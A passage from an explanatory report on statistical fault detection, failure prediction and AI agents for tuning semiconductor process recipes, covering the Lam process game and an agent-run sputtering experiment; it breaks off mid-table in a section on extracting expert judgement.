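The traditional way to detect a fault is to keep a control chart for each sensor and raise an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. If the readings follow a bell curve, each chart raises a false alarm on 0.27% of normal wafers. Goodlin, Boning and colleagues (2002), in *Simultaneous Fault Detection and Classification for Semiconductor Manufacturing Tools*, studied a Lam etcher that recorded 19 variables every second. With 19 independent charts, 5% of normal wafers would set off at least one false alarm. Chambers now often have several hundred sensors, and with 300 independent charts, more than half of normal wafers would do so.

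Hotelling's T-squared statistic avoids this by combining all the sensors in one chart:

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

Here x is the list of readings for one wafer, and x̄ is the list of average readings for normal wafers. S, the covariance matrix, describes how much each reading normally varies and which readings vary together. T² is large when a wafer's readings are far from normal, or when each reading is normal but the combination is unusual.

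Suppose a valve between the chamber and the pump opens further when more gas flows in, which keeps the pressure constant. On normal wafers, the gas flow averages 150 units with a standard deviation of 2, and the valve is 30% open with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The correlation between them, r, is 0.8. On the next wafer the flow is 148 and the valve is 31% open. The flow is one standard deviation low (f = −1) and the valve two standard deviations high (v = 2), so neither chart raises an alarm. But the valve should have closed a little when the flow fell. For two sensors, the formula becomes:

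T² = (v² − 2rvf + f²) / (1 − r²) = (4 + 3.2 + 1) / 0.36 ≈ 22.8

Goodlin and colleagues set the alarm limit as follows:

limit = F × n(m − 1) / (m − n)

Here n is the number of sensors, and m is the number of normal wafers used to calculate the averages. F comes from a standard statistical distribution and depends on how many false alarms the engineers will accept. With two sensors, 107 normal wafers and a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, F is about 6.26 and the limit is 12.6. The wafer's T² of 22.8 therefore sets off the alarm.

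When many sensors vary together, engineers often use principal component analysis first. It replaces the readings with combinations that are uncorrelated with one another. In the example, the first component is (v + f)/√2, with a variance of 1.8, and the second is (v − f)/√2, with a variance of 0.2. To get T², the software squares each component's value, divides it by that component's variance and adds the results:

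T² = 0.5/1.8 + 4.5/0.2 ≈ 0.3 + 22.5 = 22.8

The answer is the same, but it now shows that nearly all of the alarm comes from the mismatch between valve and flow. Engineers usually keep only the components with the largest variances. Here that would discard the one containing the fault, so they also need to monitor the variation that the retained components don't capture.

Even one well-designed chart can give too many false alarms if faults are rare. If one wafer in 10,000 has a real fault, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% means about 27 false alarms for every real fault. Raising the limit reduces false alarms, but the chart misses more small faults.

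### What a technician's label adds

The alarm doesn't explain why the valve and flow no longer match. Air could be leaking into the chamber, the pump could be wearing out, or the pressure gauge could be reading too high. A technician investigates, finds a leaking door seal and records it. The software can then associate that pattern of readings with a leak.

Goodlin and colleagues used labels to create a separate chart for each kind of fault. In the example, a leak chart could track v − f, which has a standard deviation of about 0.63 on normal wafers. The faulty wafer's value of 3 is 4.7 standard deviations from normal. If an earlier, smaller leak had given v = 1.3 and f = −0.7, T² would have been only 10.1, below the limit, but the leak chart would have shown 3.2 standard deviations and raised an alarm. The label therefore helps engineers detect the next leak sooner and identify it. But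 if a worn pump produces the same pattern, a technician who follows the chart will check the wrong part.

To test their charts, Goodlin and colleagues changed the power, pressure or gas flow on 21 wafers. They then edited the data so that the changed variable looked normal, as it would if its own sensor had become biased, and the software had to find the fault from the other readings. The charts identified faults and were more sensitive than common methods, as long as the engineers designed each chart to distinguish its fault from other faults as well as from normal operation.

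The test was easier than real maintenance in one important way because the engineers had caused each fault and knew the correct label. In a fab, a technician might replace three parts at once and never learn which was bad. The data also contained at most six examples of each kind of fault, and only one involving the helium pressure behind the wafer.

### Predicting how long a part will last

The best-known public test of failure prediction on a chipmaking tool is a competition described in the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society's *PHM Data Challenge 2018* (2018). The society supplied data from ion mills, which etch wafers with a beam of ions. Contestants had to predict the time until each of three faults in the helium system that cools the wafer: a leak, pressure that was too low and pressure that was too high. According to *Challenges and Opportunities of System-Level Prognostics*,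 the data covers 20 tools and 24 variables, only five of which are sensor measurements.

*Concurrent Estimation of Remaining Useful Life for Multiple Faults* describes the entry by Singh, Selvanathan and colleagues. They chose 13 variables based on their understanding of the process and calculated eight features for each. A model used these 104 numbers to give each tool a health score between 0 (normal) and 1 (faulty). If the score stayed above a threshold for long enough, the program looked for similar stretches in earlier failures and averaged how long those tools then took to fail.

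Their predictions were mediocre. The signal was probably too weak to be useful well before a failure, and closer to the failure the predictions did not consistently track the actual time remaining. Singh and colleagues thought better sensors would help most. The only direct measurements of the cooling system were the helium's flow rate and pressure, and the data had no readings from its pump or from the water that cools the helium. A technician standing beside the pump might have noticed something that was missing from the contestants' data.

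More recent papers report much better results on the same data. In *Improved WTCN-Informer Model Based on Frequency-Enhanced Channel Attention Mechanism and Wavelet Convolution*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim a fit of more than 98% for all three faults. But they tested their model on a single tool, and say that each machine needs its own model because machines differ in condition and use. Their failure sequences average 75,000 to 380,000 readings, depending on the fault. At one reading every four seconds, that is 3.5 to 17.6 days of operation, which would be enough time to order many parts if the early readings contained a usable signal.

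The competition's scoring did little to encourage such early warnings. It multiplied each error by e^(−0.001t), where t is the time left before the fault. If t is in seconds, as the organisers' description suggests, an error an hour before the fault counted less than 3% as much as the same error at the moment of the fault. A team could therefore score well with predictions that came too late for anyone to plan a repair.

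It is also unclear whether these models would prevent any unplanned stops. Ma and colleagues repeat an estimate that predictive maintenance reduces downtime by 35 to 45% across manufacturing, but they did not measure downtime on the ion mills.

### A worn wafer table

In lithography machines, loading and unloading wafers gradually wears down the edge of the table that holds them. The edge of the wafer then drops out of focus, and neighbouring lines on the chip can merge. Joo, Lee and Jeon (2026), in *A Study on Condition-Based Maintenance for Wafer Table Edge Degradation*, monitored this wear on ASML immersion scanners in a factory that mass-produces memory chips.

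About twice a month, each scanner prints thousands of marks on a blank test wafer. An optical instrument measures the marks, and software works out the focus error at each point and subtracts the errors that come from the mask and from parts of the scanner other than the wafer table. It then calculates the spread of the remaining error in a ring 140 to 147 millimetres from the centre, and how steeply the surface falls in the outermost 3 millimetres. If either number reaches its limit, the engineers get an automatic alert to replace the table.

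This is the whole chain from measurement to maintenance order, and it needs no machine learning. Most of the intelligence is in choosing what to measure. Somebody had to know that the wear is worst in those 3 millimetres and that an average over the whole wafer would hide it, and the formula codifies that knowledge.

Joo and colleagues set the limits by comparing past readings with the line widths on production wafers. After one replacement, a measure of line width at the edge recovered from 87.6 to 98.9, where 100 is normal. They say the warning comes before defects appear, but they don't give the number of days, the rate of false alarms or the downtime saved. The method detects only this kind of wear, and EUV machines would need a different design.

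### Adding a language model

Several systems from 2026 combine sensor models with language models. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (Hu, Marandi and Modarres, 2026) gives the most detailed results from a working fab. Hu works for DML Inc., which shares its name with the method, so these are effectively a vendor's figures.

Experts first draw a diagram of how faults in one part of the process affect others. Software compares new readings with the diagram, using gradual limits so that several small drifts can add up to a warning. If several causes remain plausible, a language model reads relevant maintenance records and past cases. The model can change how likely each cause seems but cannot add new causal links to the diagram. Engineers must approve new diagnostic rules before the system uses them.

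Hu and colleagues compared three approaches on 117 production lots from a fab making roughly 40-nanometre chips. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of faults found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Conventional monitoring | Language model with document search | Expert diagram and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a problem | 7.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
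| Time to find its cause | 15.2 hours | 8.9 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Engineer's time to assess an event | 72 minutes | Not given | 18 minutes |
| F1 score | 0.59 | Not given | 0.83 |

These are large improvements, but Hu and colleagues didn't test the expert diagram without the language model, so we can't tell how much the language model contributed. The test also included only cases with a confirmed cause, which left out the problems engineers never solved, where help would be most valuable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that building the diagram takes a lot of experienced engineers' time. The system therefore reduces the work of using their knowledge more than the work of obtaining it.

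Kaushik's SemiFA combines inspection images with equipment data and writes a failure report in 48 seconds. Adding equipment data and similar past cases raised the score for its reasoning by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. However, another language model gave the scores, and much of the data was synthetic, including the written explanations of the defects. The reports seem to have become more convincing, but they may not have identified more causes correctly.

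Another approach is to adapt a language model to read sensor data instead of text. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses one to predict etch depth at 89 points on a wafer. Every run had the same target conditions, so the data can't show how well the model would perform on a new recipe. Zhang, Baker and colleagues say in *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (2025) that existing models often struggle to generalise, and propose combining a separate module for each stage of manufacturing.

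Language models can also choose which conventional prediction program to run. *PHMForge* (2026) tests this in 99 expert-written scenarios, which cover rotating machinery, aircraft engines and batteries but not chipmaking tools.

### What the sensors and logs miss

Sensors cover only what a toolmaker or fab has decided to measure. Microphones and vibration sensors could take over some of the daily checks that ASML's associate engineers make by ear and eye, and Brienna Hall's thermal sensors might catch the next warped hose. Detecting the smell of overheated insulation would require a chemical sensor in the right place. Each new sensor costs money and can fail, and engineers may not know it was worth having until after a fault.

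Maintenance records often leave out the reasoning behind a repair. A technician who writes "replaced pump, OK" records the fix, but not the symptoms, the other causes considered or whether the pump was broken. Hu and colleagues list incomplete and inconsistent technicians' notes among the limitations of their system. Language models can extract more from such notes, but they can't recover an observation that nobody wrote down.

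The failure times in the ion-mill data are precise, but they record when the operator shut the tool down for maintenance. The fault may have started much earlier, and the data doesn't include that time. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when operators stop the tool, including any habit of waiting until the end of a shift. Its predictions could be useful for planning, but they don't show when the part began to fail.

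Models also have few faults to learn from. *Machine Learning Approaches for Diagnostics and Prognostics of Industrial Systems* (2023) notes that the ion-mill data contained far fewer faulty readings than normal ones, and Ma and colleagues found that one of the three faults was especially rare. A toolmaker with thousands of machines can collect more examples, but a fault that depends on an unusual recipe may still occur only once.

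Readings also drift when nothing is broken. Eigenvector Research's *Metal Etch Data for Fault Detection Evaluation*, the public version of the Lam etcher data, combines three experiments run several weeks apart. Both the average readings and the way the variables moved together changed between experiments. Goodlin and colleagues removed slow drift by subtracting the last normal wafer's readings from each new wafer's. This works for sudden faults, but it can hide slow wear in a part, which is often what a maintenance team wants to know.

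### Chambers that should be identical

Two chambers of the same model can also behave differently because their parts have aged by different amounts, they have run different recipes, and one may have newer software. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Samsung look for such differences. The usual method compares every chamber with a "golden" one that works well, but a reliable golden chamber is hard to find on a commercial production line.

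They instead compare the chambers with one another. One method measures, for each sensor, how far one chamber's distribution of readings would have to shift to match another's. Another groups similar readings and looks for chambers outside the largest group. In one example, seven tools formed the main group, three formed a second and a few others stood alone. The tools in the main group aren't necessarily working correctly, since most of the tools could share a fault.

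Similar readings don't guarantee similar wafers either. A controller may hold the measured pressure steady by opening a valve further, so two chambers can show the same pressure even though they differ. Bharadwaja H. and colleagues checked their scores mainly against the spread of the sensor data, but the scores are already a measure of how much the tools differ. A stronger test would be whether the scores predict differences in etch depth or in the number of working chips.

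A technician may know that one chamber always runs slightly warm and that this is harmless. Software can learn this easily if each chamber has its own model, which is one reason Singh and colleagues trained their models separately. But separate models each have even fewer faults to learn from, and there are more of them to maintain. The ion-mill data contained 347 recipes and 20 tools, which would make 6,940 combinations if every tool ran every recipe. *Methods for improving the reliability of semiconductor fault detection and diagnosis* warns that maintaining models for many products and machines can become a challenge.

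### Who has the data

A tool sends data to the fab through SECS/GEM, but the toolmaker decides which variables it shares. The fab can combine this data with its recipes, the wafer's history, measurements from other machines and the number of working chips. The toolmaker knows the machine's design, its internal diagnostic data and how the same parts have failed at other customers' sites.

Suppose valves from one production batch wear out early when they carry a particular gas. The fab knows which gas its valves carry but may have only two of the faulty ones. The toolmaker knows which batch each valve came from and has seen 30 failures, but doesn't know which gas each customer was using. Neither could easily find the cause alone, but an AI system with both sets of records might find it quickly.

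Chipmakers have good reason to keep their recipes secret, and they have probably become more cautious since TSMC information reached Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Toolmakers don't want fabs or rival service companies to learn enough about a machine's internal controls to copy it or repair it themselves. The two sides can share data to fix a particular fault, but that data covers only a few difficult cases, and a model also needs months of data from normal operation for comparison.

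Even published studies withhold much of the data. Joo and colleagues give line widths only relative to a normal value of 100, Bharadwaja H. and colleagues keep their raw sensor data private, and the ion-mill competition's measurements were released with the units removed. An outsider can still download data from the 20 ion mills, which Goebel (2018) shared on a NASA website in *2018 PHM Data Challenge*, and data from the 129 wafers that went through the Lam etcher in 1996. These datasets are enough to practise the methods, but they contain very little of what a service engineer at Lam or Applied Materials knows about today's machines.

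## AI that learns by running experiments on process tools

Fault-detection software learns from what a tool does in production. An AI system that can choose a tool's settings and measure the result can learn more, because it can try combinations that a fab would never run. Researchers have tested this mainly on recipes, and mostly in simulation. So far, AI has been good at the final adjustments to a recipe but has relied on people for much of the knowledge it needs at the start.

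### Lam's process game

Engineers can combine an etch tool's settings in trillions of ways. Each trial costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, tool time and electron microscopy, so an engineer typically tries only about a hundred recipes when developing a process. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Lam Research turned this job into a game to compare people with algorithms on the same problem.

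Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by choosing a recipe of 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. A simulator that Lam had calibrated with real data returned a picture of the hole and six measurements. All six had to fall within set ranges, such as a depth of 2,250 to 2,750 nanometres and a width at the top of 190 to 210 nanometres. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. Only about one random recipe in 33,000 met the target.

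Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The best, a senior engineer, met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. All the engineers used what they knew about plasmas to predict what a change would do, and 95% of their recipes changed only one or two settings. They improved quickly at first, then slowly as they tried to get all six measurements right at once.

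Three algorithms then played 100 times each, with spending capped at the best engineer's $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat that engineer. The researchers let one run continue past the cap, and it needed $739,000.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a recipe

All three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a common method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. The program starts with some random recipes, 32 in this case, and fits a statistical model to the results. For any untried recipe x, the model gives a prediction μ(x) of how far the result will be from the target, and a measure σ(x) of how uncertain that prediction is. The most successful of the three algorithms looked for the recipe with the lowest value of:

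μ(x) − κσ(x)

The constant κ sets how strongly the program favours recipes with uncertain predicted results. Suppose the model predicts that recipe A will miss the target by 10 units, give or take 1, and recipe B by 14, give or take 4. If κ is 2, A scores 8 and B scores 6, so the program tries B. B will probably be worse than A, but it could be much better, and the program will learn more from it. The program adds the result to its data, updates the model and chooses again. The other two algorithms instead favoured the recipe with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far.

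The method failed here because the algorithms were given no information about etching and their budget covered fewer than 70 recipes. Testing every combination of just one high and one low value for each of 11 settings would take 2¹¹, or 2,048, recipes and cost more than $2 million. An engineer can rule out many of these combinations without testing them, for instance because polymer would build up and stop the etch.

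The rules also put the algorithms at a small disadvantage. After the first 32 recipes, the algorithms submitted recipes one at a time at $2,000 each, while the engineers submitted an average of four per batch, which lowered the cost to $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also did not use the pictures, which might have shown an engineer why a recipe had failed.

### The expert starts and the algorithm finishes

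Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start the job and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm took over at one of five points, A to E, and received the engineer's results so far and a narrower range for each setting. When the best algorithm took over at point C, the median total cost was $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone.

Point A was too early to hand over to an algorithm, and none that took over there beat the expert in more than 43% of its runs. Between A and C, the total cost fell as the algorithm received more of the engineer's results. After C it rose again, because the engineer was still paying for experiments but no longer choosing them as well as the algorithm would have. A chart of total cost against the amount of expert data is therefore V-shaped. The V also appeared when other engineers started the job, though the savings varied.

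The narrower ranges alone raised the chance that a random recipe would meet the target from 0.003% to 0.27%, a 90-fold improvement, before the algorithm had run any experiments. The expert's main contribution was thus a rough idea of where to look, which would explain why experience saved so much money early on and so little near the end.

A fab is less certain to halve its costs. Kanarik and colleagues found the best handover point only by trying all five, and an engineer developing a new recipe would have to guess it. Their simulator gave nearly the same result each time it ran the same recipe, whereas real tools drift and real wafers differ. The researchers also expected engineers to find the algorithms hard to trust, because they changed many settings at once without explanation and often tried recipes that looked like a waste of money. An engineer who stepped in too soon could raise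 the cost.

To take over earlier, an algorithm would need some of the expert's knowledge at the start. Kanarik and colleagues suggested building that knowledge in, or transferring it from data on similar processes. Researchers have since tried both.

### Five iterations or sixty wafers

In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), Gu, Ying and colleagues try to learn the missing knowledge from data. One of them works at Lam and also worked on the process game. They train a small neural network to work backwards from the hole they want to the settings that would produce it. The network first trains on an emulator, a second network that imitates the etch tool, and then makes its final corrections using the tool itself. They report that it found a recipe in five iterations on the tool, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combination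 of expert and algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer.

These figures are not comparable. The tool was a simulation based on synthetic data, and Gu and colleagues took the other two figures from Lam's paper instead of testing every method on the same simulator. The count of five iterations also excludes the data needed to train the emulator. The experiment's listed parameters include 200 iterations on the tool, which is hard to reconcile with five.

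A more serious problem is that each iteration uses the derivatives of the tool's output, or how much each measurement would change if a setting moved slightly. A simulator can calculate these, but on a real etcher an engineer would have to estimate them. Changing the 11 settings one at a time could do this, but it would take 12 wafers per iteration, or 60 for five iterations. That might still be fewer than the 84 recipes the senior engineer needed, but the advantage would be much smaller.

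### Testing what language models know about deposition

Language models are another possible source of the expert's knowledge, because their training data includes much of the published work on etching and deposition. To use that knowledge on a tool, researchers build an LLM agent, a language model that acts through software, for example by reading a sensor or starting a recipe.

Several tests have used atomic layer deposition (ALD), which grows a film by exposing the wafer to two chemicals in turn. Each chemical reacts only until it has covered the surface, so every cycle adds about the same amount of material. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews a test in which nine models wrote commands for growing a film in a real reactor. The researchers checked the commands against the correct answers without growing the films. When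 the request named the chemicals, the models scored 0.96 out of 1 on average. When it named only the film and the models had to choose the chemicals, the average was 0.82, with individual scores from 0.39 for GPT-3.5 to 0.96 for OpenAI's o3. Models tended to do worse on processes that rarely appear in the literature.

The newest models in that test are about a year old, and some of them could already identify most of the standard chemistry. The algorithms in Lam's game lacked roughly this kind of knowledge, although naming the right chemicals is easier than guessing 11 settings for an etch.

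In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model cannot rely on published knowledge. They invented chemicals, simulated a reactor, and asked an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out how the chemicals reacted. The agent could run experiments but could see only the pressure and the weight of the growing film. With two chemicals that reacted quickly, it discovered the atomic layer deposition (ALD) process in all three attempts.

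Werbrouck and colleagues then slowed one of the reactions. To see it properly, the agent had to heat one chemical and let it flow for at least 40 seconds. It failed in all three attempts, and in three more with twice as much reactor time. Each time it settled for a process that grew very little film. After they added a sentence to its instructions saying roughly how much a single layer should weigh, the agent found the slow reaction in one of three attempts. In another, it heated the reactor until the chemical decomposed and mistook the result for ALD, and in the third it still found nothing new.

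An experienced engineer might not think that sentence worth mentioning, but without it the agent had no reason to suspect that its film was growing too slowly. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge. But three attempts are too few to measure how much the hint helped, and no engineer tried the same puzzle for comparison.

Agents can also be wrong about when they have finished. Yanguas-Gil describes an earlier test he ran, in which an agent had to find the shortest exposure times that would still grow a full layer. The test covered five simulated processes, with ten runs for each set of conditions. The agent nearly always reported success, and growth was close to the maximum. But the exposure times varied considerably between runs that started from the same point, so some must have been longer or shorter than ideal. He reports no comparison with an engineer or a conventional algorithm.

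### Lithography recipes in simulation

Lithography also uses recipes. A pattern blurs as it prints, so engineers alter the shapes on the mask to compensate. A recipe for these corrections combines general settings with thousands of rules for particular shapes, and engineers add more rules as they find new errors. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an LLM agent that could read manuals, examine the chip's layout, edit the recipe and test the result with Calibre, Siemens's commercial software for simulating printing. The study did not use a lithography machine.

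Li and colleagues tested it on 20 small areas of a chip layout, half from the layer that forms the transistors' gates and half from the first layer of metal wiring. They allowed ten trials for each area. The table shows how far the worst edge in each area was from its intended position, on average.

| Method | Gate layer | Metal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
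| Best of six other LLM agents | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without memory of earlier trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

The comparison with Bayesian optimisation is a little unfair, because that program could adjust only settings chosen in advance, while VPEvolve and the other agents could also write new rules. But VPEvolve still did much better than the other agents, especially on the gate layer.

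VPEvolve records what it learns from each trial and uses it in the next, a feature Li and colleagues emphasise. Without that memory, it still made 79% of its improvement on the gate layer and 93% on the metal layer. On the gate layer, the median error had fallen to 8.4 nanometres after the first trial, when the memory was still almost empty. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the model itself and from what people gave it, such as the manuals, engineering guidance and tools for examining the layout. It is unclear which of these mattered most, but guidance alone is not enough, since one of the weaker agents also had fixed engineering guidance.

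Memory may matter more in longer projects. Li and colleagues ran 100 trials on one area from each layer, using a different language model. On the metal layer, the version without memory got stuck at an error of 13.3 nanometres after 57 trials, while the full version reached 10.9 by the end. They ran each method only once per area and did not include a human engineer.

### An agent runs a real deposition machine

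*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a toolmaker's work, because the agent wrote recipes for a real machine and the researchers measured what the machine made. The machine, at Zhejiang University, uses sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and the atoms settle on a piece of glass. A holder moves the glass between a ruthenium source and a carbon source, and a shutter controls how long the glass is exposed to each.

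The agent had to make a mirror with 30 pairs of layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. This thickness, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at a given angle. EUV mirrors work on the same principle. However, the agent's tolerance was 3% of the average period, or about 0.2 nanometres, which is roughly 14 times the tolerance Feigl gives for every point on an EUV collector.

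The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the first run and Claude Fable 5.1 after that. It could check, upload, start and stop recipes, but it could not operate a valve or power supply directly and had no access to the laboratory's earlier recipes. A separate language model session had read the laboratory's electronic notebook and worked out how quickly each material should build up.

Even this preparation took some judgement. The notebook's page of deposition rates did not cover ruthenium and carbon mirrors. The best earlier mirror had no script or log, one analysis was attached to the wrong sample, and for two samples later analyses disagreed with the recorded values. The model session settled on rates of 0.04711 nanometres per second for ruthenium and 0.04030 for carbon. Ruthenium was supposed to make up 21.5% of each pair, so the agent calculated these exposure times:

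ruthenium: 0.215 × 6.85 / 0.04711 ≈ 31.3 seconds

carbon: 0.785 × 6.85 / 0.04030 ≈ 133.4 seconds

The table shows what happened. The researchers measured the mirrors with X-rays and calculated the average period from the measurements.

| Run | Ruthenium exposure | Carbon exposure | Period | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Nothing deposited | – |
| 2, first attempt | 31.3 s | 133.4 s | No glass in the holder | – |
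| 2, second attempt | 31.3 s | 133.4 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| 3 | 31.3 s | 133.4 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| 4 | 37.3 s | 103.6 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| 5 | 43.3 s | 103.0 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

The first two mirrors were almost identical, so the error was systematic. Carbon was building up about 30% faster than the notebook implied, while the ruthenium layers were too thin. The agent assumed that each exposure lost a little time before deposition started, which made the thickness r(t − t₀), where r is the rate, t the exposure time and t₀ the lost time. From the two measured mirrors, it estimated that t₀ was 6.07 seconds and that the rate for carbon was 0.05516 nanometres per second. Its new carbon exposure would then give:

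0.05516 × (103.55 − 6.07) ≈ 5.38 nanometres

This is the carbon thickness the design required. The next mirror had an error of 2.26%, within the 3% limit. The agent then made a second correction, mainly to the ruthenium, and the error fell to 0.79%. However, earlier mirrors made with the same exposure times had differed by 1.7%, so part of this improvement may have been luck.

The correction was easy to calculate. Scaling each exposure time by the error in thickness would have given about 39 seconds for ruthenium and 102 for carbon, close to the agent's first correction. A technician with the same measurements could have done this in a few minutes. Getting the machine to run properly was harder, and the agent needed much more help with that.

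### What people had to add

Penkov and colleagues amended the agent's instructions seven times. Three amendments added process knowledge that the calibration records lacked: how the vacuum and gas systems fitted together, what the operator would do before each session (clean and load the glass), and how to start the plasma at both sources and check that it was burning before deposition. The other four dealt with a valve, how often to check on a run, a mistake carried over from the machine's emulator, and how to file the results.

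While preparing the note about gas, Penkov found that the machine's configuration file had the argon and nitrogen labels swapped. Every recipe the agent had written for the emulator until then matched the file but was wrong for the real machine. Neither the agent nor the safety software could have detected the error from the file, because someone had to know which pipe went to which valve.

People also noticed problems that did not show up in the machine's data. In the first run, no plasma appeared, but the agent couldn't tell because the power-supply readings were out of date. Penkov saw the problem at the machine and told the agent to stop. In the next run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the agent completed the recipe with an empty holder because the machine has no sensor to detect whether glass is loaded.

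The agent did solve some problems alone. When a fault in the pressure control paused five runs in a row, the agent read the log each time and retried the step, which worked. But it overlooked a repeated error in the mirrors. The layer of ruthenium under the first pair, which was meant to be thicker than the others, came out a third too thin in all four mirrors, yet the agent kept almost the same exposure time throughout. It used the final run to deposit a single ruthenium film and measure the deposition rate, although Penkov thought another mirror would have been more useful. The film confirmed that ruthenium was building up 36% more slowly than the notebook implied. The agent then revised the exposure time, but the experiments ended before anyone could test it.

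### Would a person have done better?

Penkov and colleagues had planned to compare the agent's mirrors with one made from a new recipe written by a person, but they never made that mirror. Without it, we cannot be sure whether the initial 20% error was the agent's fault, though it probably wasn't. In April and May 2026 the laboratory had used almost the same exposure times, 31 and 133 seconds, with older control software, and got a period of about 6.85 nanometres. Something about the machine or its software must have changed, and a person who trusted the notebook would probably have made the same mistake. An experienced engineer might have trusted it less and deposited a test film first.

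The study also covers only four mirrors, which the agent made on one machine from one pair of materials. The researchers chose that pair because its X-ray measurements are easy to interpret. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software and the notebook. The researchers list 16 defects and blame none of them on the agent, though they discuss its bad decisions separately. In their favour, they set the 3% limit before making any mirrors, and many of the defects they list are in products from Penkov's company.

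### What recipe knowledge consists of

These studies suggest that much of what a process engineer knows about recipes is relational. Penkov and colleagues could write down what the agent lacked once they noticed it, just as Werbrouck and colleagues could state the weight of a layer in one sentence. The difficulty was finding out what to write. An agent that keeps failing at the same point can help reveal what is missing, because it doesn't share the habits that let the laboratory's staff work around a wrong label.

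Nobody at the laboratory, however, could have told the agent the correct deposition rate for carbon, because it no longer matched the records and nobody had measured it again. An expert's advantage would have been knowing when to doubt an old measurement. The agent learned the new rate from two mirrors, but it may have to measure the rate again whenever the machine changes.

None of these studies let an LLM agent play Lam's game without any of the expert's results, so it is still unclear how well a language model could replace the expert who starts the job. The game uses well-known gases, so a recent model would probably start much closer to the target than a random recipe does. Even if it couldn't match a senior engineer, it might get close enough for a Bayesian algorithm to take over.

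Experiments run by AI can also give engineers codified knowledge they did not have before. Penkov and colleagues cite a sputtering system that used Bayesian optimisation, without a language model, to grow gallium oxide films. Researchers turned its data into a set of rules, and a person who followed them made a less disordered film than the algorithm had. The person's film scored 163 on a standard measure of disorder, and the algorithm's scored 182.

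### Why tuning a tool differs from designing one

All these studies started with a real or simulated tool that could already do the job. Kanarik and colleagues checked beforehand that some recipes would meet the target. The designers of a new tool don't know whether any settings will work, and they have to decide what settings it should have. Cymer's engineers could not have reached 250 watts by tuning their 2011 light source, because it had no pre-pulse. Someone had to think of hitting each droplet twice and then build a laser system that could do it. VPEvolve comes slightly closer to design because it adds new rules to a recipe, but only kinds of rules that Calibre already accepts.

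Designers also get less useful feedback than the agent did. The X-ray measurement showed which layer was too thick, and exposure time was an obvious thing to change. When a new tool fails, the cause could be any of its parts or an interaction between two of them. Trying a different design often means making new hardware, which takes much longer than changing a recipe.

Toolmakers also do a lot of tuning, and AI could help with that sooner than with design. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that a job such as matching two chambers, or moving a recipe to another tool, may need little human guidance at the start, because someone has already found settings that nearly work. ASML faces a similar problem when it adjusts a newly assembled lithography machine, which took 20 to 30 days in the early 2000s. An AI system might shorten this where software controls the adjustment, but it would need a technician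 or a robot to move a part or reroute a cable.

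## Language models that extract and pass on experts' judgement

In Lam's process game, the expert's main contribution was a rough idea of where to look. To pass on this kind of judgement, a toolmaker would have to find out what its experts do and why, and then put the answer into a form that a novice or a machine could use. Language models might help with both steps, because they can read thousands of past cases and answer a novice's questions during a job. Most of the evidence so far comes from outside toolmaking.

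Many companies tried expert systems in the 1980s, but most stalled while collecting the experts' knowledge. Interviewers known as knowledge engineers asked experts how they made decisions and turned the answers into if-then rules, such as "if the pressure rises while the gas flow stays constant, check the pump". Computers could follow the rules easily, but the interviews took a long time, experts left out what they did without thinking, and somebody had to revise the rules whenever the equipment changed.

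### Learning from tutors' replies

Cho and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota, tried to avoid interviewing experts by having a language model infer their reasoning from what they did. They used conversations between maths tutors and primary school pupils, which Wang and colleagues had published in 2024. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake, the novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given instead.

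Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps, which served as the experts' own account: work out what type of error the pupil made, choose a strategy, and decide what it is meant to achieve. Cho and colleagues then gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps. The second is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and later ones include asking questions that lead the pupil to the mistake.

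To see whether these steps helped people, Cho and colleagues recruited 500 people online who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone saw three worked examples and then wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues excluded people who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 85 to 99 in each group. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts' for the same mistakes.

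| Guidance | Gap to the experts (points) | 95% confidence interval |
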